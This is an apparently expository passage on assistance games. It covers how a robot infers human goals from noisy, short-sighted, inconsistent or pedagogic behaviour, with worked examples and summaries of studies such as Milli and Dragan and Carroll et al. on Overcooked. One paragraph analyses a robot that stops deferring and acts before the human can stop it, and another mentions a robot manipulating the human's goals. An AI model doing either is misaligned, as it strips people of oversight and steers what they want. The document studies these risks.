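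Consistent mistakes can be worse because they give the robot no reason to doubt the human. Suppose the human wants blue but has the convention backwards and presses red three times. The robot is now 91% sure that she is reliable and 96% sure that she wants red. A robot with β fixed at 3 would be even surer that she wants red, and both robots would fetch the wrong object.

Collecting more data doesn't always separate the human's goal from her mistakes, and neither does fixing the scale of the rewards, as Kleine Büning and colleagues did. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer, from a single set of behaviour, both a person's reward and how she chooses, as Skalse and Abate note in their 2024 paper.

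Estimating β can also lead the robot to stop deferring to the human. In the earlier example, the action is worth 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, so waiting for her decision is better than acting only if she errs less than 25% of the time. The robot initially assigns a 90% chance that she is reliable, with an error rate of 5%, and a 10% chance that she decides at random. Her expected error rate is 9.5%, so the robot waits. Then, in another task, she does something odd that a random human is ten times as likely to do as a reliable one. Her expected error rate rises to 29%, so the robot acts without waiting. In the button game, losing confidence in her made the robot more cautious because its best option without her guidance was to do nothing. Here its best option without her guidance is to act, so losing confidence in her removes her chance to stop it.

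## When the human looks less far ahead than the solver assumes

A robot that estimates β lowers its estimate when a human does something that none of the goals on its list explains. A short-sighted human may never do that, because everything she does can make sense for some goal on the list other than her own.

In a constructed game, two goals are equally likely and the human moves first. Under goal 1 she can send a signal, which reduces the reward by 1, or stay silent. Under goal 2 she can only stay silent. The robot then chooses between an action for goal 1, an action for goal 2 and a safe action. The action that matches her goal gives a reward of 3, the one for the other goal gives 0, and the safe one gives 2 under either goal.

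If the human looks ahead to the robot's move, the robot does best to serve goal 1 when she signals and goal 2 when she stays silent. The pair then earns 3 − 1 = 2 under goal 1 and 3 under goal 2, or 2.5 on average.

Now suppose she multiplies the next step's reward by a discount factor δ, although the solver assumes that she counts it in full. Under goal 1, signalling is worth 3δ − 1 to her and silence is worth 0, so she never signals if δ is below 1/3. The robot still treats silence as certain proof of goal 2, and it is wrong half the time:

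| Human | Robot trusts silence | Robot always plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Farsighted | 2.5 | 2 |
| Short-sighted (δ below 1/3) | 1.5 | 2 |

The human's silence is evidence for goal 2 only if she would have signalled under goal 1. Trusting silence gains 0.5 with a farsighted human and loses 0.5 with a short-sighted one, so a designer who can't tell users apart should have the solver trust silence only if more than half of them look ahead.

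Her mistakes are systematic. She stays silent every time she has goal 1, so more data won't correct the error. Adding noise to the human model doesn't help either. Given the trusting plan, a farsighted human with goal 1 values signalling at 2 and silence at 0, so a Boltzmann model with any positive β predicts that she signals more than half the time. After a silence, the robot gives goal 1 a probability below 1/3, and serving goal 2 still looks better than playing safe.

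The human may also know exactly how the robot will respond. In that case, explaining its policy to her would not change what she does, but a smaller penalty for signaling might. With δ = 0.2, she signals whenever the penalty is less than 0.6.

### A second set of values for her

The generalized update can't represent this human because it computes her Q-values from the plan's α-vector, which adds up reward the way the pair's score does. Her choices follow from a different sum. A solver can handle this by keeping a second list of values for each plan. Write W_σ(s; θ) for what the plan σ is worth by her own discounting. Her Q-values are then

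Q_h(s, a_H; θ, σ) = R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + δ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × W_v(a_H)(s′; θ)

The solver uses Q_h to predict how often the human takes each action. It averages the shared Q-values, weighted by those probabilities, to get the plan's real score, and averages Q_h the same way to get W for the next step back. With δ = 0.3 and goal 1, signalling has a shared Q-value of 2, but she values it at −0.1 and stays silent. The trusting plan's score falls to 1.5, and the solver correctly chooses to play safe. The planner from Kleine Büning and colleagues similarly kept a second set of values.

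For a constant discount factor, this requires one extra list per plan. *Human irrationality* also models myopia as a fixed horizon, where the human counts the next h steps equally and ignores everything later. This requires h − 1 extra lists, because a plan's value over five steps depends on its replies' values over four, and so on. Modeling a human who considers only the immediate reward requires no extra lists.

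Pruning is a bigger problem. In another constructed version of the game, the robot can serve either goal with a quick job, which earns 2.8 after one step, or a thorough job, which earns 3 after two. Let δ be 0.4. If the human expects a thorough job, signalling is worth 0.4² × 3 − 1 = −0.52 to her, so she stays silent. If she expects a quick job, signalling is worth 0.4 × 2.8 − 1 = 0.12, so she signals. A robot that answers a signal with a quick job and silence with a thorough one therefore earns 1.8 under goal 1 and 3 under goal 2, an average of 2.4.

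A solver that prunes would miss this plan, as it missed the non-refundable tickets, because the quick job is no better than the thorough one at any belief. It would be left with a human who never signals and a safe action worth 2. To be sure of keeping the best plan, the solver could discard a plan only if another had the same value to her in every state, and few plans will match that closely. As with the tickets, the robot would also have to commit to its reply in advance.

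A fixed human model avoids both problems if the human's short-sighted habits depend only on the state and her goal. But a solver that uses a fixed model can't discover that rewarding her sooner would get her to signal.

### Inferring goals from inconsistent choices

A constant discount factor at least keeps a person's plans stable. Behavioural scientists often find that people instead discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight such as 1/(1 + t), which can make a plan that looks good today look bad tomorrow.

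*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. At the start, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has paid for membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

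Her choice depends on whether she anticipates this. A *naive* planner buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner predicts that she won't exercise and doesn't buy it. A *resolute* planner sticks to her original plan and exercises. All three have the same reward function and discounting, so a robot that knows only those two things can't predict what she will do.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's goals and biases together from the path they take through a small grid to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but it passes a donut shop and she turns in there at the last moment. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the cafe. The program assigns probabilities to many combinations of tastes, beliefs, noise and discounting,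 including whether the person is naive or sophisticated, and updates them by Bayes' rule.

From Alice's walk, the program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts on the way. In another test, the same person ended up at the donut shop on two walks and took the long way round to the cafe on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe. A model without inconsistent discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed the third walk to noise.

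If a robot meant to help Beth assumes that she is farsighted, it may offer her the shorter route and lead her past the temptation she was avoiding.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. In another test, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the cafe twice rated temptation the most plausible explanation for walks like Alice's and Beth's. These answers suggest that the program reasons somewhat as observers do, but because the walker was fictional, they don't show that it would be right about a real person's preferences.

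### When short-sighted behaviour reveals more

Short-sightedness can make a human's goal easier to infer. In one simulation in *Human irrationality*, a robot tried to work out which of four reward functions a driver had as she merged into traffic. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever her reward was. When she planned only three or five steps ahead, she still merged there for some rewards, but left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed.

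The robot knew the driver's horizon in each case. It learned almost nothing about the reward from watching her drive with a seven-step horizon. With a three-step horizon, it gained about one bit, enough to narrow four equally likely possibilities to two.

The human in this comparison acts alone, so the farsighted driver had no reason to teach the robot, as she might in an assistance game. The silence game shows the opposite effect, because a human has reason to send a signal that requires a sacrifice now only if she cares what happens next. A correctly modelled short-sighted human can therefore be more informative than a farsighted one when her ordinary actions reveal the goal, but less informative when the robot depends on deliberate signals.

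The benefit also disappears if the robot mistakes her short-sightedness for noise. In a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away, a human who looks only four steps ahead may not consider the larger one. A robot that assumes she is farsighted but noisy concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one. Inference with the wrong model could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping the prior.

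A rough model of myopia was often enough to avoid this. The robot usually did better when it assumed the right kind of human irrationality but the wrong amount than when it used the standard Boltzmann model. It also did better when it mistook a short horizon for a steep discount factor, or the reverse. This suggests that a crude second set of values may be worth having in an assistance-game solver, although these simulations tested only inference from demonstrations and didn't include a robot helping the human.

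A solver may be unable to infer the human's goal even if it models her foresight perfectly. Suppose she gives the next step's reward a weight of 0.2 and is indifferent between doing nothing and taking some action. The action might give no reward now or later, or it might give -1 now and 5 at the next step, which she also values at 0. A farsighted helper should take the action in the second case, where the total reward is 4, but her behaviour is the same in both cases.

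Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly any environment where episodes have a limited length. For any reward function, another produces the same behaviour in the human but has a different best policy for a farsighted planner. The only exception is when she and the planner give the next step the same weight relative to the present. Even unlimited data about her behaviour in that environment can't show which of the two reward functions she has. Their proofs allow any reward function, though, so a robot with a short list of possible goals may still be able to tell those goals apart.

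### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

In all these examples, the robot starts with some idea of how the human plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what the robot could learn without that idea. They split a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, but they generously assume it already knows what she would do in every situation.

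Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. For example, the planner might ignore the reward and always act the same way. If the robot can't rule out any planner, then whatever it does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

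An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- she wants nothing and follows a fixed set of rules;
- she earns a point for doing whatever she in fact does, and greedily collects points;
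- she loses a point for doing whatever she does, and greedily tries to score as low as possible.

Every sensible explanation of the human's behavior also has an opposite, in which she wants the reverse of what she seems to want and always plans in a way that defeats her own goals. The program needed to describe this opposite explanation is only slightly different, and a robot that believed the explanation would work against her.

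Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, but the theorems don't show this. One reason for the conjecture is that a sensible explanation must describe in great detail how far the human falls short of her goals in each situation.

One reply is that a very complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If human actions really do come from something like goals and planning, the shortest program might contain both. The argument also seems to prove too much. A physicist could "explain" every event in history with a law that lists them all, yet such laws don't stop physicists from finding better ones.

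The comparison with physics fails when the robot has to act, because a person who wants tea and a person who hates tea but plans perversely need opposite kinds of help, even if they behave identically. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two physical theories will always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use to predict. A strict preference for shorter programs might decide between the two explanations of the person's behavior, since flipping the planner and the reward takes a few extra symbols. But each version is the flip of the other, and the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter.

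Steep discounting is a more ordinary example. In the game with quick and thorough jobs, a human with δ = 0.4 values the quick job at 1.12 and the thorough one at 0.48 when she makes her move. The robot should do the quick job if her impatience is part of what she wants, and the thorough one if it is a bias. Her choices are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which job counts as helping her.

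Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions *normative assumptions*. They note that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions. An assistance game includes several in its list of goals, its prior and its human model. With only two goals and a known δ, the robot in the silence game can work out the right plan. But the theorem implies that the human's behaviour alone can't confirm that the designer chose the right assumptions.

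*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* describes a case where this could be dangerous. The robot's first action can manipulate the human into pursuing a different goal. To recognise that her original goal is the real one, the robot needs an assumption about which influences on her are legitimate. It can't learn that from her behaviour, and the problem wouldn't arise if it could already identify every manipulative action.

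Another approach is to learn the planner from data with weaker assumptions, such as that people are close to noisily rational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, explored this approach. According to *Human irrationality*, the benefit over a Boltzmann model was very limited, and Shah and colleagues blamed their neural network planner, which was less reliable than exact planning. Testing these methods on people is also hard, because a researcher can't check the inferred goals without already knowing what the people want.

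### Fitting foresight to real people

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests one such assumption, that a person's reward stays the same while the number of steps she looks ahead changes with the situation. It uses recordings of 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. The table gives the share of actions that each model predicted correctly in episodes not used to train it.

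| Model | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inference with a full horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One short horizon | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of horizons, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of horizons, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

A single short horizon accounted for more than half of the improvement in the pedestrian task but less than a third in the highway task. Near other vehicles, the model gave more weight to short horizons for pedestrians and to long ones for drivers. A solver that assigns each user one fixed horizon could not represent these changes, but training the more flexible model took at least four times as much computing time as training the standard one.

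Direct imitation still predicted people best, so the case for modelling foresight depends on whether it improves the inferred goals. The study doesn't settle that, because it mainly measures imitation. The rewards inferred with varying horizons were fairly similar to those from the standard method, with average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Neither task included a robot assistant. The Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues did, but it varied the assistant, not how far ahead people looked.

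Kim and colleagues also gave each simulated planner a learned estimate of how good its position would be after the last step it considered, so it had some information about what lay beyond its horizon. In the silence game, a human like this might signal without thinking about the robot's next move if she had learned from earlier rounds that signalling turns out well.

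## When the human does not know how the robot will respond

A human who chooses perfectly and looks ahead to the end of the game can still mislead a robot if she is wrong about how it will interpret her. The block game shows how much this can matter. Goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose people want goal A 10% of the time, and the robot starts with the matching probability, b = 0.1.

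Pedagogic and literal humans both place the next block at the side for goal A. For goal B, a pedagogic human always places it on top, while a literal human chooses the side half the time. The pragmatic robot always adds its own block at the side. The literal robot does so only after a top block, because a side block raises its probability for goal A only to 18%. This constructed calculation gives the rewards:

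| Robot | Human | Reward under goal A | Reward under goal B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |

Choosing the pragmatic robot gains 0.2 if the human is pedagogic and loses 0.7 if she is literal. It is therefore the better choice only if more than about 78% of users are pedagogic. For any b below 1/3, the gain is 2b, the loss is 1 − 3b, and the required share is (1 − 3b) / (1 − b):

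| b | Gain with a pedagogic human | Loss with a literal human | Share of pedagogic users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% |

When b is 1/3 or more, the two robots act alike, so it makes no difference which one the designer picks.

### Which mismatch is worse

Milli and Dragan prove that the order of the four averages is the same in every game where the players share a reward. Write U(human, robot) for the expected reward of a pair. Then

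U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

Each inequality takes one step to prove. The first holds because the pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her. The third holds because the literal robot is likewise a best response to the literal human. The second holds because Milli and Dragan define a pedagogic human as one who does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human would. This definition allows her to teach imperfectly, and even to choose an action that isn't her best, as long as her attempts to teach don't make the outcome worse.

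A pragmatic robot with a literal human therefore never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. Both of the literal robot's scores also lie between the pragmatic robot's two scores, so the literal robot has the better worst case. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot may be the safer choice if a designer doesn't know which kind of human the robot will meet.

However, the two mismatched pairs differ in both the robot and the human, and a designer can choose only the robot. The designer therefore has to compare what the pragmatic robot gains with pedagogic humans against what it loses with literal ones, and the theorem doesn't establish which is larger. In the block game, the loss is larger when b is 0.1 and the gain is larger when b is 0.3. A designer who cares about the average result and thinks half of all users are pedagogic should choose the literal robot in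 the first case and the pragmatic robot in the second.

### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people, which Mark Ho and colleagues had collected for a 2016 study of teaching. Participants moved through small grids to reach a goal worth 10 points. The other tiles came in three colours. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, which made eight possible reward functions, and stepping on a dangerous tile lost the participant 2 points. The participants knew which colours were safe, and the robot had to infer this from their routes.

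One group earned money only for their own points. The other group learned that they would also earn the points of someone who would watch their route and then play on a different grid. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles.

The robot guessed the reward function it considered most probable. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with the literal group than the literal robot was with the teaching group. The literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with the teaching group, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. But the theorem says the pragmatic robot should do at least as well as the literal robot with a pedagogic human, and it did better in simulations with such a human.

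The people who were trying to teach therefore can't have behaved like the pedagogic human in the robot's model. This is partly because some of them hardly taught at all. The literal model fit 89.7% of the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

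In another model, each person mixes the two styles, choosing each move pedagogically with probability α. The best single value for the teaching group was 0.5, but people varied a lot. The pragmatic robot was still 97% accurate with everyone at 0.5, but its accuracy again fell to 90% with a separate α for each person.

This explains only part of the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways that hurt the pragmatic robot more. The participants also believed they were teaching a person, and they might have taught a robot differently.

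### Why a better prediction can lead to a worse inference

Giving the pragmatic robot the mixed model of the human did not make it more accurate, even though that model predicted the teaching group far better than either pure model did. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can improve at predicting what people do without improving at inferring what they want.

They use an example with nine observations to prove that this can happen. The human has one of two goals and three possible actions. Two actions each occur under only one goal, so observing either one reveals the goal. The third action is ambiguous and occurs once under goal 1 and twice under goal 2. The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and assigns the ambiguous action the same probability under either goal. The second model wrongly assigns it twice the probability under goal 2.

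The robot starts with equal probabilities for the two goals. After the ambiguous action, it gives goal 2 a probability of 1/2 with the first model and 2/3 with the second. Goal 2 was correct two times out of three, so the robot does better with the second model, even though that model is less accurate.

The second model helps because its error cancels out an error in the robot's prior. Goal 2 accounts for six of the nine observations, so the robot's prior of one half is too low. With the right prior and a perfect human model, no other model would do better in the long run. But designers have to choose between imperfect models, and the one that predicts best may not be the best for inferring goals.

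### Control for people who don't know they have it

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are more responsive to the human and so give her more control, even when the robot's model of her is wrong. They don't test this claim with a human who differs from the robot's model, but the four pairings in the block game do.

The claim about control is correct here. When b is 0.1, a human who wants goal A can never get it with the literal robot. With the pragmatic robot, even a literal human who wants A always gets it, because she would place her block at the side anyway.

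But she may not know she has this control. A literal human who wants goal B thinks the side and the top are equally good, so half the time she chooses the side, and the pragmatic robot completes the wrong shape. Since 90% of people want goal B, the pair builds the wrong shape in 45% of games, compared with 10% for the literal robot.

"Responsive" also needs a careful reading, because the literal robot, not the pragmatic one, changes its move in response to the human's. The change cancels out the choice she made.

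The defence is stronger when the robot's prior is wrong. Suppose the robot still believes that 10% of people want goal A, but 50% do. With a literal human, the pragmatic robot now earns 1.5 on average and the literal robot earns 1. The pragmatic robot does better with literal humans whenever more than a third of them want goal A. It is therefore less vulnerable than the literal robot to a mistake about what people usually want, but more vulnerable to a mistake about how the human signals. A designer who trusts the prior more than the human model has reason to choose the literal robot.

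### A pilot study with twelve people

Malik and colleagues compared the two kinds of robot in a pilot study of their kitchen game. Twelve people aged 18 to 25, ten of them with a technical background, cooked with a virtual robot. The game had three ingredients and two steps, and the robot moved first at each step. Each participant played four games with each robot, and each game had between two and five possible recipes.

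Across all the games, pairs with the pragmatic robot made the right meal somewhat more often, but the difference wasn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08). The difference depended on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). The pragmatic robot was clearly better with five recipes, and the two robots performed similarly with two, three or four. Each robot was tested in only twelve games at each number of recipes.

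The pragmatic robot's advantage was clearer in participants' opinions than in their success rates. Nine of the twelve found it easier to work with, and ten preferred it. Participants also rated it higher on every scale, including trust and capability.

But the researchers had told participants how each robot would interpret them. They described the pragmatic robot as a "student" that expected to be taught and the literal one as an "observer" that would learn by watching, and said which was which. The study therefore doesn't test people who don't know how the robot will respond. The labels may also have affected the ratings, since a student may sound more cooperative than an observer.

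Many participants said they behaved much the same with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot. If this is typical, people may teach without being asked, at least in a short game with a few recipes. Malik and colleagues caution that teaching may be harder in longer games and that people without technical training may behave differently.

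The pragmatic robot did better here than with Milli and Dragan's data, and the tasks may explain some of the difference. The kitchen participants knew the robot's role and could watch its moves as they played, whereas the grid participants had to produce a whole route without seeing how the learner interpreted it.

### Agents trained with copies of themselves

People can fail to coordinate with a robot even when it knows exactly what they want. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks try to serve as many onion soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Both know the goal, so any failure comes from how they work together.

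A common way to train game-playing programs is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games such as Go, because an agent that expects perfect play only benefits when its opponent makes a mistake. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent expects to earn 3 and gets 7 because its opponent chose badly. In the cooperative version, the agent tries for an outcome worth 8 that needs its partner's help, but the partner makes a mistake and they earn 1, the worst possible result.

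Agents that train together can also develop conventions that nobody else would understand. In the card game Hanabi, for example, a pair of agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Similarly, a pair in an assistance game could agree that a blue button means a red object.

Carroll and colleagues compared an agent trained by self-play, one trained with a population of other agents, and one trained with a model that imitated recordings of people. They had about 16 recordings of two people playing together in each kitchen. In simulations, the first two agents did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with a separate model of human play. The agent trained with the imitation model did considerably better with that separate model.

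They also tested a planner that resembles the coordinator from the exact solution. It computes the best joint plan, carries out its own part, and plans again after seeing what its partner did. It too did well with a copy of itself and badly with simulated people, largely because its plans assumed they would move more efficiently than they did. Giving the planner an exact model of its partner fixed the problem. But when it planned with one imitation model and played with another, it could get stuck in loops.

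In the user study, 60 people each played five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). It had the highest score in three kitchens and scored about the same as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two kitchens.

In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and would wait beside it while the human filled the bottom one. In another, the cooks had to move around a ring, and the agents usually acted as if everyone would go in a particular direction. They kept bumping into people who went the other way until those people gave up and moved.

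The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learned the agents' habits. In the smallest kitchen, for example, a self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone was blocking it, and people learned to keep out of its way. These players started without knowing the robot's policy and learned some of it within a few minutes. The imitation model didn't adapt, so the agent trained with it never learned to take advantage of a partner who does.

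### Working with a stranger

Researchers call the broader problem *zero-shot coordination*. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as cooperation between agents and independently trained partners they have never interacted with before. The usual approach is to train the agent with many different partners so that it can't rely on one convention.

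This can work with people. In a user study for *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people cooked in the ring-shaped kitchen with agents trained in several ways. Only the agent trained with deliberately varied conventions scored higher on average than an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

Training with varied partners helps only if their goals vary too. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that has both onions and tomatoes, where onion soup takes fewer moves. Partners trained to maximise the score all make onion soup, however different their conventions are. An agent that has practised only with them spoils the soup of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook with tomatoes. In assistance-game terms, the agent learned about many ways to signal but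 only one goal.

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, because it would need more general ways of coordinating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. In one game, two agents earned a reward by meeting at either of two places. Agents trained by self-play on many maps could handle new maps, but they still formed their own conventions. With a new partner on a new map, they earned about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and maps.

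To train that agent, Zhang and colleagues first trained a set of partners by self-play across many kitchens. They kept early, middle and late versions of each partner, so the set included beginners and experts. The final agent then practised with all of them while learning to predict what the kitchen would look like at the next step, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens that this agent had never trained on. They scored highest with this agent and found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The researchers could estimate from the agent's internal state whether a partner was an early, middle or late version, and the estimate became more accurate as a game went on. The estimate also loosely matched how much Overcooked experience people said they had.

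In one situation, the agent held an onion and could put it in either of two pots. It used the nearer pot when its partner was well trained, relying on the partner to finish filling it. With a beginner, the agent took the onion to the other pot, which needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

This kind of adaptation deals mainly with a partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues note that the agent's internal state reflects broad skill rather than a particular partner's detailed intentions. A highly skilled cook may still have no idea how the agent interprets her.

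Another approach is to use signals that strangers are likely to understand without practice. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) train agents to pay attention to the same prominent objects and use that shared focus to coordinate. They report better results with unfamiliar partners.

In a related argument about the block game, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the pedagogic convention to a *Schelling focal point*, a solution that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion, such as meeting at noon. But a focal point doesn't help a literal human, who doesn't realise that her move is a signal.

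### Estimating how deeply she reasons about the robot

A robot could also try to learn how much the human understands about it. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* does this for a human and a robot who steer the same machine. Before they start, the program computes five possible human policies, one for each level of reasoning. The human at the lowest level ignores the robot, and the human at each higher level plays a best response to the robot policy designed for the human one level below.

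While the machine runs, the robot repeats these steps many times a minute:

1. It predicts how the machine would have moved under each of the five human policies.
2. It measures how far each prediction was from the actual movement and adds this to the policy's running total.
3. It gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−β × total error).
4. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over all five policies.

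The robot infers what the human did from the machine's movement, so it doesn't need to measure her action directly. It also doesn't have to commit to a single guess about her reasoning.

In one simulation, the human's reasoning level kept changing, with level 3 the most common. The KL divergence between the true mix of levels and the robot's estimate fell from 0.471 to 0.002 in eight seconds. The same kind of human was harder to identify in a simulation of a robot arm, where the divergence fell only from 0.946 to 0.476 after a minute.

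In the first task, averaging over the five policies reduced the robot's total cost by 40.1% compared with responding only to the most likely one, and by 27.5% compared with blending five ready-made robot responses. The reduction came mostly from the robot doing less, and the human had to work slightly harder than with either alternative.

The study's humans were all simulated, and they always followed a mix of the five policies the robot already knew. The robot also knew the human's goal, but in an assistance game the robot has to infer both her goal and her reasoning level from the same actions. For example, when b is 0.1 in the block game, a side block may come from a pedagogic human with goal A or a literal human with goal B.

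Watching more games may not show the robot which of these two explanations is right. A literal human who wants goal A 10% of the time puts their block at the side in 55% of games, and so does a pedagogic human who wants goal A 55% of the time. A robot that sees only their moves can't tell them apart, but after a block at the side, it should put its own block on top if the human is literal and at the side if the human is pedagogic.

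Telling the robot after each game which shape the human wanted would solve this problem. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that she is equally likely to be pedagogic or literal. It should interpret her literally until the probability that she is pedagogic passes 78%. Each time she plays the top for goal B, the odds that she is pedagogic double, so the probability rises to 67% after one such game and 80% after two, when the robot switches to the pragmatic interpretation. A literal human has a one in four chance of triggering this switch by playing the top both times, but the robot will know she is literal the first time she plays the side for goal B.

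A real robot would have to allow for human mistakes. Otherwise, it would take a single careless move by a pedagogic human as proof that she is literal. It would also need some way to find out what she had wanted, such as asking her or noticing that she took the shape apart.

### Telling people what the robot will do

In the block game, a designer could avoid the problem by telling users, "The robot will put its block at the side." Someone who hears this and wants goal B will put her own block on top. She behaves exactly like a pedagogic human, although she has reasoned only about where the blocks will go, not about what the robot believes. The pair earns 2 every time. If some users ignore the explanation and act literally, the pragmatic robot is still the better choice as long as at least 78% of users act on it.

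Telling someone how the literal robot will reply wouldn't help her if she wants goal A and b is 0.1, because neither of her moves gets her that shape.

The one-sentence explanation describes what the robot will do, which is easier to use than a description of how it reasons. People who read Malik and colleagues' labels learned that one robot expected to be taught, but still had to work out which ingredient would teach it best. In a larger game, a designer can't list every reply the robot might make, so people would have to rely on a general description or learn from experience, as the Overcooked players did.

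According to the theorem, a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, so people lose nothing by teaching a robot that doesn't expect it. A robot that expects teaching can do much worse if the person isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan therefore suggest that researchers help people to teach instead of building robots that assume they already do, and that simpler robots might be easier to teach. But the theorem assumes that the human's teaching never makes things worse, and a real person who misunderstands the robot may choose a signal that confuses it.

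There is little evidence on how much explanations help real people. Malik and colleagues told all twelve participants about both robots, so their pilot had no comparison group that had to work out what the robot expected.
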